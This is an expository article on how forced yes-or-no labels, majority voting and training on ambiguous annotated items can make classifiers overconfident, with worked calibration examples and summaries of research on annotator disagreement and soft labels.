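# Forced yes-or-no labels on ambiguous cases and model overconfidence

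## What makes a case ambiguous, and what a forced label records

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as photographs into "cat" or "dog", or online comments into "offensive" or "not offensive". Instead of writing the sorting rules by hand, programmers usually collect examples, ask people to label them, and have the program adjust itself until its answers match the labels. The people who label the examples, called annotators, usually face a forced choice, in which they must pick exactly one of the listed answers and cannot answer "unsure" or "both". This does little harm when the answer is plain. But some items are ambiguous, meaning that competent, attentive people answer them differently or are each unsure. A yes-or-no label leaves out that doubt, and a program trained on many such labels may come to assign its answers more certainty than the evidence supports.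 Whether it does depends partly on what the labels recorded.

### From five answers to one label

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) uses a tweet from the Covid-19 pandemic, "2nd wave about to be a bitch", to illustrate how swear words divide annotators. The tweet comes from a collection of more than 10,000 English tweets, in which five paid online workers marked each tweet as offensive or not. Suppose three workers find this one offensive and two read the swear word as emphasis. The usual procedure, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, stores only the majority label, "offensive", and drops the vote count. A tweet that all five workers found offensive gets the same label, so the classifier trains on the two tweets as equally good examples of offence.

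Many items never reach a vote because only one annotator labels them. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) wrote that this was standard practice for the vast majority of examples, often more than 90 percent. They also objected to the yes-or-no form, because an annotator asked whether a sentence expresses some property cannot answer that it partly does, or that the sentence is unclear.

Written guidelines can narrow the choice further. Under one set from 2002, annotators had to assume that geographic relations are static, so a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" of the capital counts as placing her in the capital, although on one clear reading she has left it. Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines remove disagreement but don't improve the labels.

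### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can split three to two for several reasons. One of them may have made a mistake. Sandri and colleagues give the example of a harmless tweet, beginning "In a singular voice, art across the world", that was labeled "offensive". Or the item may lack the information needed to decide. A blurred photograph might show a cat or a small dog, and a sharper picture would show which. Similarly, the tweet "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" is missing whatever came after the colon.

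Other sentences are complete but still have two readings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". The grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk, but common sense tells the reader that it is the bird. Common sense helps less with an exchange quoted in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022), where the answer to "Everything ok?" is "I'm just mad at my agent", which could be read as a yes or a no.

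A case can also be ambiguous because the category has a vague boundary. No exact point separates an offensive remark from a hateful one, so each annotator has to choose a threshold. Chew and colleagues imagine two people judging "You're being ridiculous." One always calls it offensive and the other never does, yet both are applying their own threshold correctly. A conflict of values is a more fundamental source of disagreement. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) points out that liberal and conservative raters may judge the tone of political content consistently but by different standards. A tighter definition of "tone" would not reconcile them unless it adopted one group's standard.

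Of these causes, only the slip plainly calls for correction, because the label does not match the annotator's judgment and the annotator would withdraw it on a second look. Voting also works well on slips. If five annotators each independently label an item correctly 90 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99 percent of the time. But this calculation assumes that a right answer exists. Suppose instead that 60 percent of the population finds a tweet offensive and 40 percent does not. A random panel of five will return "not offensive" about 32 percent of the time, and a panel of five thousand will almost always return "offensive", but neither result corrects a mistake.

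Chew and colleagues compared the two notions of error. For each of 500 sentence pairs, four annotators judged whether the second sentence follows from the first and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When an error meant departing from the group's consensus, its odds were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the rest. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. The other measure, which counts a label as an error if its own author later rejected it, is more informative. Although annotators departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous items, the odds that they later rejected their own labels were about two-thirds of those on other items.

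How common each cause is depends on the task. Sandri and colleagues had a linguist assign a main cause to 2,574 tweets on which the five workers had not been unanimous:

| Main cause of disagreement | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (political bias, swearing, threats) | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguity (sarcasm, metaphor, rhetorical questions) | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
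| Sloppy annotation | 12 | 0.5% |

Strict screening of the workers partly explains why there were so few slips, and a project with looser screening would have more. The categories are also less clear-cut than they appear in the table. About 40 percent of the tweets had more than one cause, and a second linguist who coded a sample of 200 agreed with the first only moderately. In sentence inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, loose word meanings play a larger part. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) gives the example of whether people infer advances in electronics from "technological advances".

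### Shared uncertainty and population splits

For a question about certainty, how sure each annotator is matters more than why annotators disagree. Annotators may each be unsure about an item (shared uncertainty), or each may be sure but disagree with the others (a population split). Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, call the first "ambiguity" and the second "disagreement". A blurred photograph tends to produce shared uncertainty, and a conflict of values tends to produce a split.

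A yes-or-no form can make them look alike. The hypothetical votes below show how, for an item put to 100 people:

| What the 100 annotators think | Votes, yes to no | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| All are sure of yes | 100 to 0 | yes |
| All put yes at 60 percent, and each gives the likelier answer | 100 to 0 | yes |
| All put yes at 60 percent, and each says yes six times in ten | about 60 to 40 | yes |
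| 60 are sure of yes, 40 are sure of no | 60 to 40 | yes |

When everyone is unsure about a case, their votes can look like perfect agreement or like a split, depending on how they choose an answer. Keeping the full vote count helps somewhat, but it doesn't show whether people were unsure or held opposing views.

A graded scale can record more than a yes-or-no label. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) showed sentence pairs to 50 raters each, who moved a slider to mark how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After the researchers removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the ratings should form a single hump, wide for hard items and narrow for easy ones. Most pairs showed a single consensus, but about 20 percent had a second hump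 containing a nontrivial share of the ratings. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Where a model that allowed extra humps differed from the single-hump model, it usually predicted held-out ratings better. A mark in the middle of the slider is still ambiguous, because it may mean that the first sentence leaves the matter open or that the rater cannot tell.

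Another approach is to ask the same person again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) took 50 high-disagreement items from each of four language tasks and had 16 people label all of them twice, two weeks apart. People repeated their own answer 74 percent of the time and matched one another's 67 percent of the time. If the disagreement came only from people holding different but stable views, the first figure would be close to 100. So much of what looks like difference between people also occurs within one person, from hesitation or inattention. The researchers had hoped that repeat answers would separate subjective items from ambiguous ones, but they report that this failed. Two trained colleagues who tried to sort the items by reading them could hardly agree on which were which.

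Distinguishing individual doubt from group disagreement matters in practice because the remedies differ. Chen and Zhang had people rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of comments, using a tool that scored doubt and disagreement separately. Among the most doubtful tenth of items, extra context reduced doubt by 21 percent for word pairs and 26 percent for comments. Among the most divided tenth, guidelines developed through group discussion reduced disagreement by 22 and 11 percent, respectively. Adding context to every item, whether or not it was needed, raised disagreement slightly. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski saw a stronger effect of this kind, with the variance of ratings rising from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. They call the result exploratory because longer texts also tire readers. Even so, the claim that raters only needed more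 context is a guess until someone tests it.

### What the classifier learns from a label

Before answering, a classifier computes a raw score for each category. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive" become 7.39 and 1, which gives 88 percent and 12 percent. The probability of the top answer, here 88 percent, is the model's confidence. A finite gap between the scores never gives exactly 100 percent.

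Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, and the standard loss is cross-entropy. When the target is a majority label, the loss on an item is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label. If the label is "offensive", the loss is 0.51 for a model that gave it 60 percent, 0.13 at 88 percent, and 0.01 at 99 percent. The loss always falls as the probability rises, whether five annotators chose the label or three.

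A soft label is a target that gives each answer a probability, usually the share of annotators who chose it. For the three-to-two tweet it would be 0.6 and 0.4. Write p for the target's probabilities and q for the model's, and the loss becomes

−(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂).

Now the loss is 0.67 for the model that put 60 percent on "offensive", 0.93 for the one at 88 percent, and 1.85 for the one at 99 percent. The lowest possible loss is at exactly 60 percent. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason, which is that this loss equals the entropy of the target plus the KL divergence. The entropy measures how spread out the target's probabilities are, which the model cannot change, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the target and is zero only when they match.

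These calculations treat one tweet in isolation. A real classifier learns from thousands of tweets, and similar tweets with opposite majority labels pull its probabilities back towards the middle. The formula alone therefore does not prove that majority labels make a model overconfident.

Soft labels built from votes also miss uncertainty that annotators share. If everybody leans 60 percent towards yes and votes yes, the soft label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Wu and colleagues instead ask annotators how confident they are and, optionally, for a second choice. Someone who is 70 percent sure contributes 0.7 to the first choice and 0.3 to the second, and the soft label is the average over annotators. This can record shared uncertainty if people judge their own confidence reasonably well. People often differ in how well they do this, and Wu and colleagues tried adjusting each person's figures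 by how often others agreed with them, which helped on one of their two datasets.

### Noise or information

For a long time most dataset builders treated disagreement as measurement error. Dawid and Skene's influential 1979 statistical method assumes that every item has one hidden true answer, and uses the votes to estimate both that answer and each annotator's error rates. Under that assumption, a split vote reflects unreliable annotators rather than an ambiguous item, as Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field. In *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) trace doubts about the single-answer assumption to work from 2005 on what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, and call the assumption "a convenient idealization".

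Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement "is not noise but signal". In one of their examples, a sentence links a contrast agent used in medical scans to a disease. Some annotators marked the disease as something the agent causes, others as a side effect, and most experts could not tell from the sentence which was meant. Aroyo and Welty still rated workers as low quality if they kept disagreeing with both the crowd and every other worker. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later found evidence that some disagreements reappear in new ratings. Plank proposed the name "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right, and she distinguished this variation from attention slips. She also accepts a single truth where people largely agree, such as on whether an image contains a bird.

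Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven major venues and concluded that the "ground truth" approach still treats human disagreement as technical noise.

There are decent reasons to collect only one label per item. Single labels are cheap, and on a fixed budget, collecting five answers per tweet means labeling a fifth as many tweets. Singh and colleagues, who want many answers per item to become the default, concede that such data is scarce and usually costs more. Some disagreement is also error. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, where annotators kept confusing "negative" with "neutral". The researchers attributed this confusion, which was steady from batch to batch, to indirect phrasing in the texts. In the later batches, however, confusion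 rose among all the labels, and they found signs that annotators were labeling without paying attention. A model trained on those votes as if they expressed opinions would learn errors caused by fatigue.

*Quantity vs Quality* (2022) offers the most direct evidence for majority voting. The researchers trained one network on every repeated label and another on the majority label from the same data, and the second performed better at every noise level they tried. But they simulated the noise, so labels disagreed only because some were wrong. That is a fair model of annotators' slips, but a poor model of the tweet about the second wave, which has no correct label to recover.

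Decisions are often binary, but the labels recorded for them don't have to be. A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, and makes that choice only after the annotators have answered. If the site kept the three-to-two count instead of only the majority label, it could later choose to remove only what four in five people find offensive, without asking everybody again.

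## What counts as overconfidence when people disagree

A model that gives the label "offensive" a probability of 93 percent may be overconfident, underconfident or exactly right, depending on what the 93 percent is supposed to match. For an ambiguous tweet, it could be the majority label or the share of people who find the tweet offensive. These are the same when everyone agrees. Some items also have a factual answer that votes can't settle, such as whether a mole in a photograph is cancerous.

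### Calibration and its usual measure

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent should be right. The model is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are.

A single labeled item can't reveal this, because the answer is simply right or wrong. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore pools many items. Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 50 to 60 percent, 60 to 70 percent and so on. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. Then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

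ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the number of items, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose a model answers 60 items with an average confidence of 90 percent and gets 48 (80 percent) right. It answers another 40 with an average confidence of 60 percent and gets 24 (60 percent) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

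ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so an ECE of 0.06 could come from underconfidence or overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin, as Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. The number of bins can change which model appears worst calibrated. In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) trained four language models to judge whether an indirect reply means yes or no. The smaller of two GPT-Neo models had the highest ECE with five bins (0.295), but BERT-large had the highest with 100 bins (0.334).

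### The same model under two standards

The formula also doesn't define "right". Most studies count an answer as right if it matches the majority label. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) also draw one annotator's answer at random for each item, compute the ECE against the drawn answers, and average over 100 such draws. They call this "true-label" calibration, although "true" here means only that an annotator gave that answer.

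The two standards can give opposite verdicts. Take 100 items on each of which 60 percent of people would say yes. A large panel votes on every item, and because a large panel seldom misses a 60 percent leaning, its majority says yes on 93 of them. A model answers yes to all 100 with a confidence of 0.93. All the items fall into one bin, so the calibration error is a single gap:

| Model's confidence in yes | Against the panel's votes (93% yes) | Against a random annotator (60% yes) |
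|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | calibrated | 33 points overconfident |
| 0.75 | 18 points underconfident | 15 points overconfident |
| 0.60 | 33 points underconfident | calibrated |

A confidence of 0.75 is too low by one standard and too high by the other. The vote standard also depends on the size of the panel. If five people had voted on each item, the majority would have said yes on about 68 of the 100, and a confidence of 0.93 would be 25 points too high even by the vote standard, although neither the model nor public opinion had changed. The two standards are the same on items where everyone agrees.

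Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argued that researchers should not measure calibration against majority labels when people disagree about the answer. They reasoned that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if its probabilities equal the shares of people who gave each answer, and they showed that ECE violates this requirement. Their test used ChaosNLI, a sentence-inference dataset in which 100 people judged whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They used roughly 1,500 pairs for which no answer had received more than three votes from an earlier panel of five. They built an "oracle" that output the human shares for each pair as its probabilities. Its top answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100 percent, yet its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, a trained language model with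 an accuracy of 74 percent, had a lower, and therefore better, ECE of 0.14.

Because the oracle was right in every bin, its ECE is 1 minus its average confidence. Given its score, the majority answer had 75 percent of the votes on average. To reach an ECE of zero, the oracle would have had to give 100 percent confidence to answers that a quarter of people rejected.

This is a strong argument against using ECE on majority labels to judge how well a model represents human opinion. But ECE correctly measures the oracle's underconfidence about what the majority of 100 people will answer. If a panel's majority vote decides whether a website keeps a comment up, a user who wants to know the panel's verdict is better served by an estimate of 93 percent than by one of 60 percent.

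Tao and colleagues accept the criticism but keep ECE, scoring answers against a random annotator instead of the majority. The oracle then does well, because an answer it gives 60 percent confidence matches 60 percent of annotators. But pooling items can still hide errors. For example, a model could give every answer a confidence of 0.75 when annotators are unanimous on half the items and evenly split on the rest. If its answers matched 75 percent of annotators on average, its ECE would be zero, even though its confidence would be 25 points too low on every clear item and 25 points too high on every ambiguous one. Baan and colleagues therefore want to compare probabilities with human answers one item at a time.

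### Confidence in an answer or a forecast of answers

A model that puts yes and no at 50 percent each may lack the knowledge to answer, or it may be predicting that people will divide evenly. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) separates these two readings. If the probability is the model's confidence, it should indicate how likely the model is to be wrong, so that a question-answering system can decline questions it would probably get wrong. If it is a forecast of human answers, it should match the share of people who would give each answer. The paper found that common explanations of calibration blur the difference. One is that an event given a 70 percent probability should occur 70 percent of the time, but the event could be the model answering correctly or a person choosing that label.

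They think both kinds of information are necessary and that one set of probabilities can't represent both. Ordinary training produces a single estimate for each item, with no measure of how uncertain that estimate is. They propose using the model's probabilities to forecast human answers and estimating the chance of error separately, for instance with a second program trained to predict the model's mistakes. Such a system could report that opinion on a tweet probably divides 60 to 40, and also that it has seen few similar tweets. They concede that treating probabilities as forecasts has practical limits. Even when a dataset has several answers per item, nobody knows exactly how many are enough or how to separate real variation from careless answers.

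There is a good reply on behalf of people who want confidence and not a forecast. A patient with a suspicious mole wants to know how likely it is to be cancer, which is a different question from how many dermatologists would call it cancer. Vote shares are then the wrong standard, because the votes are only evidence about a fact. Hanada and Futami work out what follows if annotators are fallible witnesses of this kind. Let a be the chance that an annotator says yes when the truth is no, and b the chance that the annotator says yes when the truth is yes. If the true share of yes among some group of items is m, the annotators' share of yes will be

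a + (b − a)m.

Suppose annotators label 10 percent of harmless moles as cancer and catch 70 percent of cancers. If half the moles in a group are cancerous, they will label 40 percent of the group as cancer. A model that gives each mole in the group a 50 percent chance of cancer is calibrated to the true diagnoses but looks 10 points overconfident when compared with the annotators' labels. Changing the model to match those labels would be worse for patients because it would understate their risk.

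Hanada and Futami observed this effect in tests. One test used ACSIncome, a set of US census records, to predict whether a person earned more than a certain amount, with simulated annotators who sometimes gave the wrong answer. Adjusting the models' probabilities to match the annotators' average answers raised the error against the true answers from 6.6 to 9.2 points. Correcting first for the annotators' estimated error rates lowered it to 0.8. In another test, three real people labeled each photograph as an animal or a vehicle. Matching their vote shares cut the error against the annotators from 2.8 points to under half a point, but increased the error against the dataset's original labels.

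Hanada and Futami's correction assumes that, among items with the same true label, an annotator's error rate doesn't vary with the model's score. That is doubtful for ambiguous items, which are often hard for both people and models, and Hanada and Futami say they could not verify it for the photographs. The correction also requires a true answer, which a biopsy can supply for the mole. But if reasonable people differ over whether a tweet is offensive, there is no true answer for a and b to refer to, and the spread of human answers is the better standard.

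### Measuring the gap item by item

When models are judged against human answers, accuracy is a poor guide to how well they match the spread of those answers. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 systems that grade cyberbullying comments on Instagram as mild, moderate or severe. All five annotators chose the same grade for only 4.1 percent of the 9,553 comments. Systems with about the same accuracy against the majority label could differ greatly in how closely they matched the spread of the annotators' grades.

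The table lists several measures that directly compare the annotators' shares, p, with the model's probabilities, q. The example values are for one of the 100 items above, where people split 60 to 40 and the model gives yes a probability of 93 percent.

| Measure | Definition | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q | 0.33 | whether the model is too sure or too unsure |
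| KL divergence | sum of p × ln(p/q) over the answers | 0.43 | the same, and a few extreme items can dominate the average |
| Entropy gap | entropy of q minus entropy of p | −0.42 | which answer the model favors |
| Entropy correlation | how similarly the two entropies rank many items | needs many items | the overall level of confidence |

Total variation distance is the easiest to interpret because, with two answers, it is the difference in percentage points. KL divergence is much more sensitive to near-certainty. If the model's confidence rises from 93 to 99 percent, total variation distance rises only from 0.33 to 0.39, while KL divergence rises from 0.43 to 1.18. KL divergence becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. Many papers therefore report Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each set of probabilities lies from the average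 of the two and never exceeds 1 (with logarithms to base 2).

The entropy gap does distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A negative value means that the model's probabilities are more concentrated than the human answers, which is overconfidence in the sense that matters here. But the gap is zero if a model gives yes a 40 percent probability when 60 percent of people say yes, because a 40–60 split is as spread out as a 60–40 split. Entropy correlation misses even more. A model that gave 99 percent to its answer on every unanimous item and 97 percent on every evenly divided one would rank the items perfectly by disagreement but be far too sure about the divided ones.

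Because of these blind spots, which model looks better can depend on the measure. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) trained RoBERTa to detect moral concerns, such as care or fairness, in tweets. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels gave a worse Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.153 against 0.139), about the same total variation distance, and a slightly better entropy correlation (0.535 against 0.505).

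Their entropy gaps, which compare the model's uncertainty with the annotators', measure overconfidence more directly. The version trained on majority labels was more certain than the annotators on tweets and Reddit posts, but less certain on a third dataset of arguments labeled for human values. The version trained on soft labels was less certain than the annotators on all three, and on the Reddit posts it was unsure even where the annotators agreed. The majority-label result may understate overconfidence, because Falk and Lapesa averaged the probabilities of five separately trained networks, which tends to spread probabilities out.

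All these measures depend on a decent estimate of the share of people who would give each answer. If 60 percent of the population would say yes, a model that outputs exactly 60 percent will differ from the yes share among five random annotators by 17 points on average, just by chance. With 100 annotators, the average difference is about 4 points. Some of the apparent error in studies with three or five annotators per item is therefore sampling noise.

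Even 100 answers don't capture all of the annotators' disagreement and uncertainty. Baan and colleagues point out that the share of annotators choosing each label can hide groups who answer differently from each other. They also reprint the ChaosNLI instructions, which told annotators who felt uncertain to "just choose the best category" and warned that low accuracy could disqualify them. This forced choice can make shared uncertainty look like agreement, so a model that rightly showed some doubt about a pair could count as underconfident.

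### A hundred labels or a few ratings

Collecting 100 answers per item is too expensive for most projects. Jiang and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative, in which two or three people rate on a slider how likely the second sentence is to be true, given the first. To compare a model with these ratings, they combine its probabilities for the three labels into one score, weighting "follows" by 1, "neither" by 0.2 and "contradicts" by 0. A model that gives the labels 50, 30 and 20 percent, in that order, scores 0.5 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.56. If people's average rating is 0.70, the error is 0.14.

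The researchers scored four trained models and an untrained baseline on the ChaosNLI pairs, once against the 100 labels and once against the slider ratings. Both methods ranked the five in the same order, but the slider ratings separated the top two less clearly. Their errors were 14.4 and 16.1 points against the labels, and 23.1 and 23.6 against the ratings. Five models are also a small sample for claiming that the two methods generally agree.

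Jiang and colleagues proved that errors in the score set a lower bound on the model's full calibration error. The bound was loose, at 8.4 points for the best model, whose actual error was 14.4. A model with a large error in its score must therefore be miscalibrated, but a model with a small one may be too, because very different sets of probabilities can produce the same score. In one ChaosNLI pair, 100 annotators judged whether a woman who "crafts a design on a loom" is sewing. Of these, 35 said it follows, 31 said neither and 34 said it contradicts, which gives a score of 0.41. A model would get the same score by putting 26 percent on "follows", 74 percent on "neither" and nothing on "contradicts", even though 34 annotators chose "contradicts". Jiang and colleagues reply that pairs with many votes for both extremes are rare. That makes ratings a reasonable way to save effort when ranking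 models on this task, but a weaker test on items where people hold opposite views.

### Whether models hesitate where people disagree

Many researchers have assumed that the items people disagree on are also hard for models, so that a model's low confidence could stand in for human disagreement. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, tested this with 29 language models. Twenty-four were small versions of BERT, and the other five were larger, with about a billion parameters each. They trained the models on majority labels from two sentence-inference collections, SNLI and MNLI, and tested them on the ChaosNLI pairs drawn from each.

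For every pair they computed the entropy of the 100 human answers and several signs of difficulty for the models. One was the average entropy of the models' probabilities. Another was the number of answers a model has to list to include the majority label 90 percent of the time, a method called conformal prediction. A third, from what researchers call training dynamics, was how little probability the models gave the majority label over the course of training. The table shows how well each sign ranked the pairs in the same order as human disagreement, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation:

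| Sign of difficulty | SNLI, small models | SNLI, larger models | MNLI, small models | MNLI, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the models' probabilities | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Number of answers to list | 0.38 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Low probability during training | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The relation is weak on SNLI and close to absent on MNLI. One reason is that a model's entropy is as low when it is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right, and Mickus and colleagues found that models fail more often on items that divide people. The training-dynamics figure does better because it uses the majority label, so a confident mistake counts as difficulty. But this also means nobody can compute it for an unlabeled item.

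Mickus and colleagues then tried soft labels on a third dataset, DynaSent, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. The correlation between model entropy and human entropy rose from 0.12 to 0.20 for the larger models and barely changed for the small ones. DynaSent has only five answers per sentence, which limits how high the correlation could go. The researchers also didn't tune the models individually, and they expect more accurate models to follow human disagreement somewhat better.

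Newer models don't clearly track human disagreement without training on the task. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to name the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The spread of a model's 40 answers correlated with the spread of human answers at only 0.20 to 0.24, while a much older RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of comments reached 0.47. The four language models were all small or inexpensive, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones. They also differed from the annotators on comments where every annotator chose the same emotion. On those comments, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between model and human answers was 0.31 to 0.56 for the four models, against 0.10 for RoBERTa. Some of the distance counted as poor calibration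 therefore comes from models applying the categories differently from the annotators, even where the annotators all agreed.

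## Which step creates the false certainty: the forced choice, the vote or the training

Models often show little doubt about items that divide people, but that does not prove that yes-or-no labels are the cause. One or more of three steps could add the certainty: the annotator converts an opinion into one of the listed answers, the dataset builder reduces several answers to a majority label, and a training program fits the model to the result. Many datasets have only one answer per item, so no vote takes place. The remedy depends on which step is at fault. A builder who kept the separate answers can drop the vote and train again, but nobody can reconstruct how sure the annotators were if they had no way to record it.

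### Forced choices without a vote

Imagine 10,000 tweets that a classifier cannot tell apart, each of which 60 percent of people would call offensive. One randomly chosen person labels each tweet and has to answer yes or no. About 6,000 labels will be "offensive" and 4,000 "not offensive". The classifier has to give all the tweets the same probability of being offensive, q, so its average loss is

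−(0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)).

This is the loss for a soft label of 0.6 and 0.4, and it is lowest when q is 0.60. The classifier learns the share of people who would say yes, even though no annotator expressed doubt and each tweet has only one answer. Forced choices alone are therefore not enough to make a model overconfident about how people will answer.

Collecting more answers per tweet leaves this target unchanged, provided that the builder keeps them all. Suppose three of five annotators call a tweet offensive, and the classifier trains on each answer separately. Its average loss on the tweet is

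[3 × (−ln q) + 2 × (−ln(1 − q))] / 5 = −(0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)).

The two sides are equal for every q, so training on separate answers and training on vote shares move the classifier towards the same probabilities. The totals differ only when some tweets have more answers than others. In training on separate answers, a tweet with ten answers then counts twice as much as one with five, unless the programmer corrects for it.

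### What the vote adds

Now suppose that a panel votes on each tweet and the classifier sees only the majority label. To find how often the majority says yes, add up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of the panel says yes. The table gives the result for three levels of public opinion:

| Panel size | 55% of people say yes | 60% say yes | 80% say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 80% |
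| 3 | 57% | 65% | 90% |
| 11 | 63% | 75% | 99% |
| 51 | 76% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A classifier trained on the majority votes of 11-person panels learns to give a 75 percent probability of yes to tweets that 60 percent of annotators would label yes. That probability is calibrated for predicting the panel's verdict but 15 points too high for predicting a random annotator's answer, so the vote creates overconfidence only when the model is judged against individual annotators.

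The largest figures in the table come from large panels that few projects can afford. With three annotators, the vote adds at most about 10 points, however opinion is divided, and with five it adds at most about 15. If a model trained on three-person votes is 30 points more confident than its annotators' answers warrant, the vote cannot fully explain the gap.

### How the inflation grows with the number of annotators

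Real classifiers don't treat all items alike. They compute a score from an item's features, and Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out what voting does to those scores. In their basic model each item is a list of numbers, x, drawn from a normal distribution. A fixed list of weights, θ*, turns the numbers into a score s by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Each of m annotators then independently says yes with probability

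1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A score of 0 means that people are evenly split, and a score of 0.41 means that 60 percent say yes.

Cheng and colleagues compare two classifiers of this form, called logistic regression, one trained on every separate answer and the other on majority labels. The weights a classifier learns have a direction, which determines which items get a yes, and a length, which determines how fast confidence rises as items get further from the boundary between yes and no. Doubling every weight therefore changes no answers but raises the classifier's confidence in all of them.

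As the number of items grows, the classifier trained on all the answers recovers the direction and length of θ*, and its probabilities match the annotators' shares. The classifier trained on majority labels also recovers the direction, but its weight vector is too long by a factor that grows with the square root of m.

The proof starts from symmetry. Nothing in the votes favors a direction other than the true one, so only the length, t, remains to be found. Write z for an item's position along the true direction, with 0 at the boundary, t* for the true length, and ρ for the probability that the majority picks the likelier answer. The loss is lowest when two averages over all items are equal:

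average of |z| × (1 − ρ) = average of |z| / (1 + e^(t|z|)).

The left side measures how often the majority goes against the more likely answer, and the right side measures how often the classifier predicts that it will. Both give more weight to items further from the boundary.

In a large panel of size m, the share of yes answers varies by chance on the order of 1/√m, so the majority goes against the likelier answer only for items in a band of about that width around the boundary. The proportion of items in the band and the values of |z| inside it are both on the order of 1/√m, so the left side shrinks like 1/m. The right side shrinks like 1/t², so the two sides can stay equal only if t grows like √m. For large panels, the length t is about 0.91 × √m × t*.

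With 51 annotators, this factor is about 6.5. An item that 60 percent of people would label yes has a true score of 0.41, which the factor raises to about 2.6, or a probability of 93 percent, matching the table above. An item at 80 percent rises to about 99.99 percent.

Someone who receives only the majority labels cannot calculate the true length of the weights without knowing how the labels were produced. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for any other length and any other panel size, there is a curve for the annotators' probability of saying yes that would produce exactly the same pattern of majority labels. Even when the curve and the panel size are known, the labels become less informative about the true length as the panel grows, because the outcome of almost every vote becomes practically certain.

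The theorem relies on the strong assumption that every annotator's answers follow the same scores and differ only by chance. A population with divided opinions can still meet this assumption if each item goes to a fresh random sample of people, because their answers then vary like independent draws from public opinion. The assumption fails if the same few annotators label everything and hold opposite views.

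### Where majority labels do better

The same analysis includes a result in favor of voting. If some annotators are more decisive than others, or if their answers don't follow the logistic curve at all, the classifier trained on all the answers has the wrong model of its annotators. The variance of its estimate of the direction then stays about constant as the number of annotators, m, grows, whereas it would fall like 1/m if the model were right. For the classifier trained on majority labels, the variance falls like 1/√m whether or not that model is right.

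A majority label records only whether more than half of the annotators said yes. Training on majority labels therefore still works despite many errors in the assumed curve, as long as each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong on each item. With enough annotators, these labels can yield better yes-or-no answers, but not better confidence, because the √m inflation remains when the model is wrong. Cheng and colleagues also show that estimating the curve, or each annotator's reliability, from the data can restore the faster improvement.

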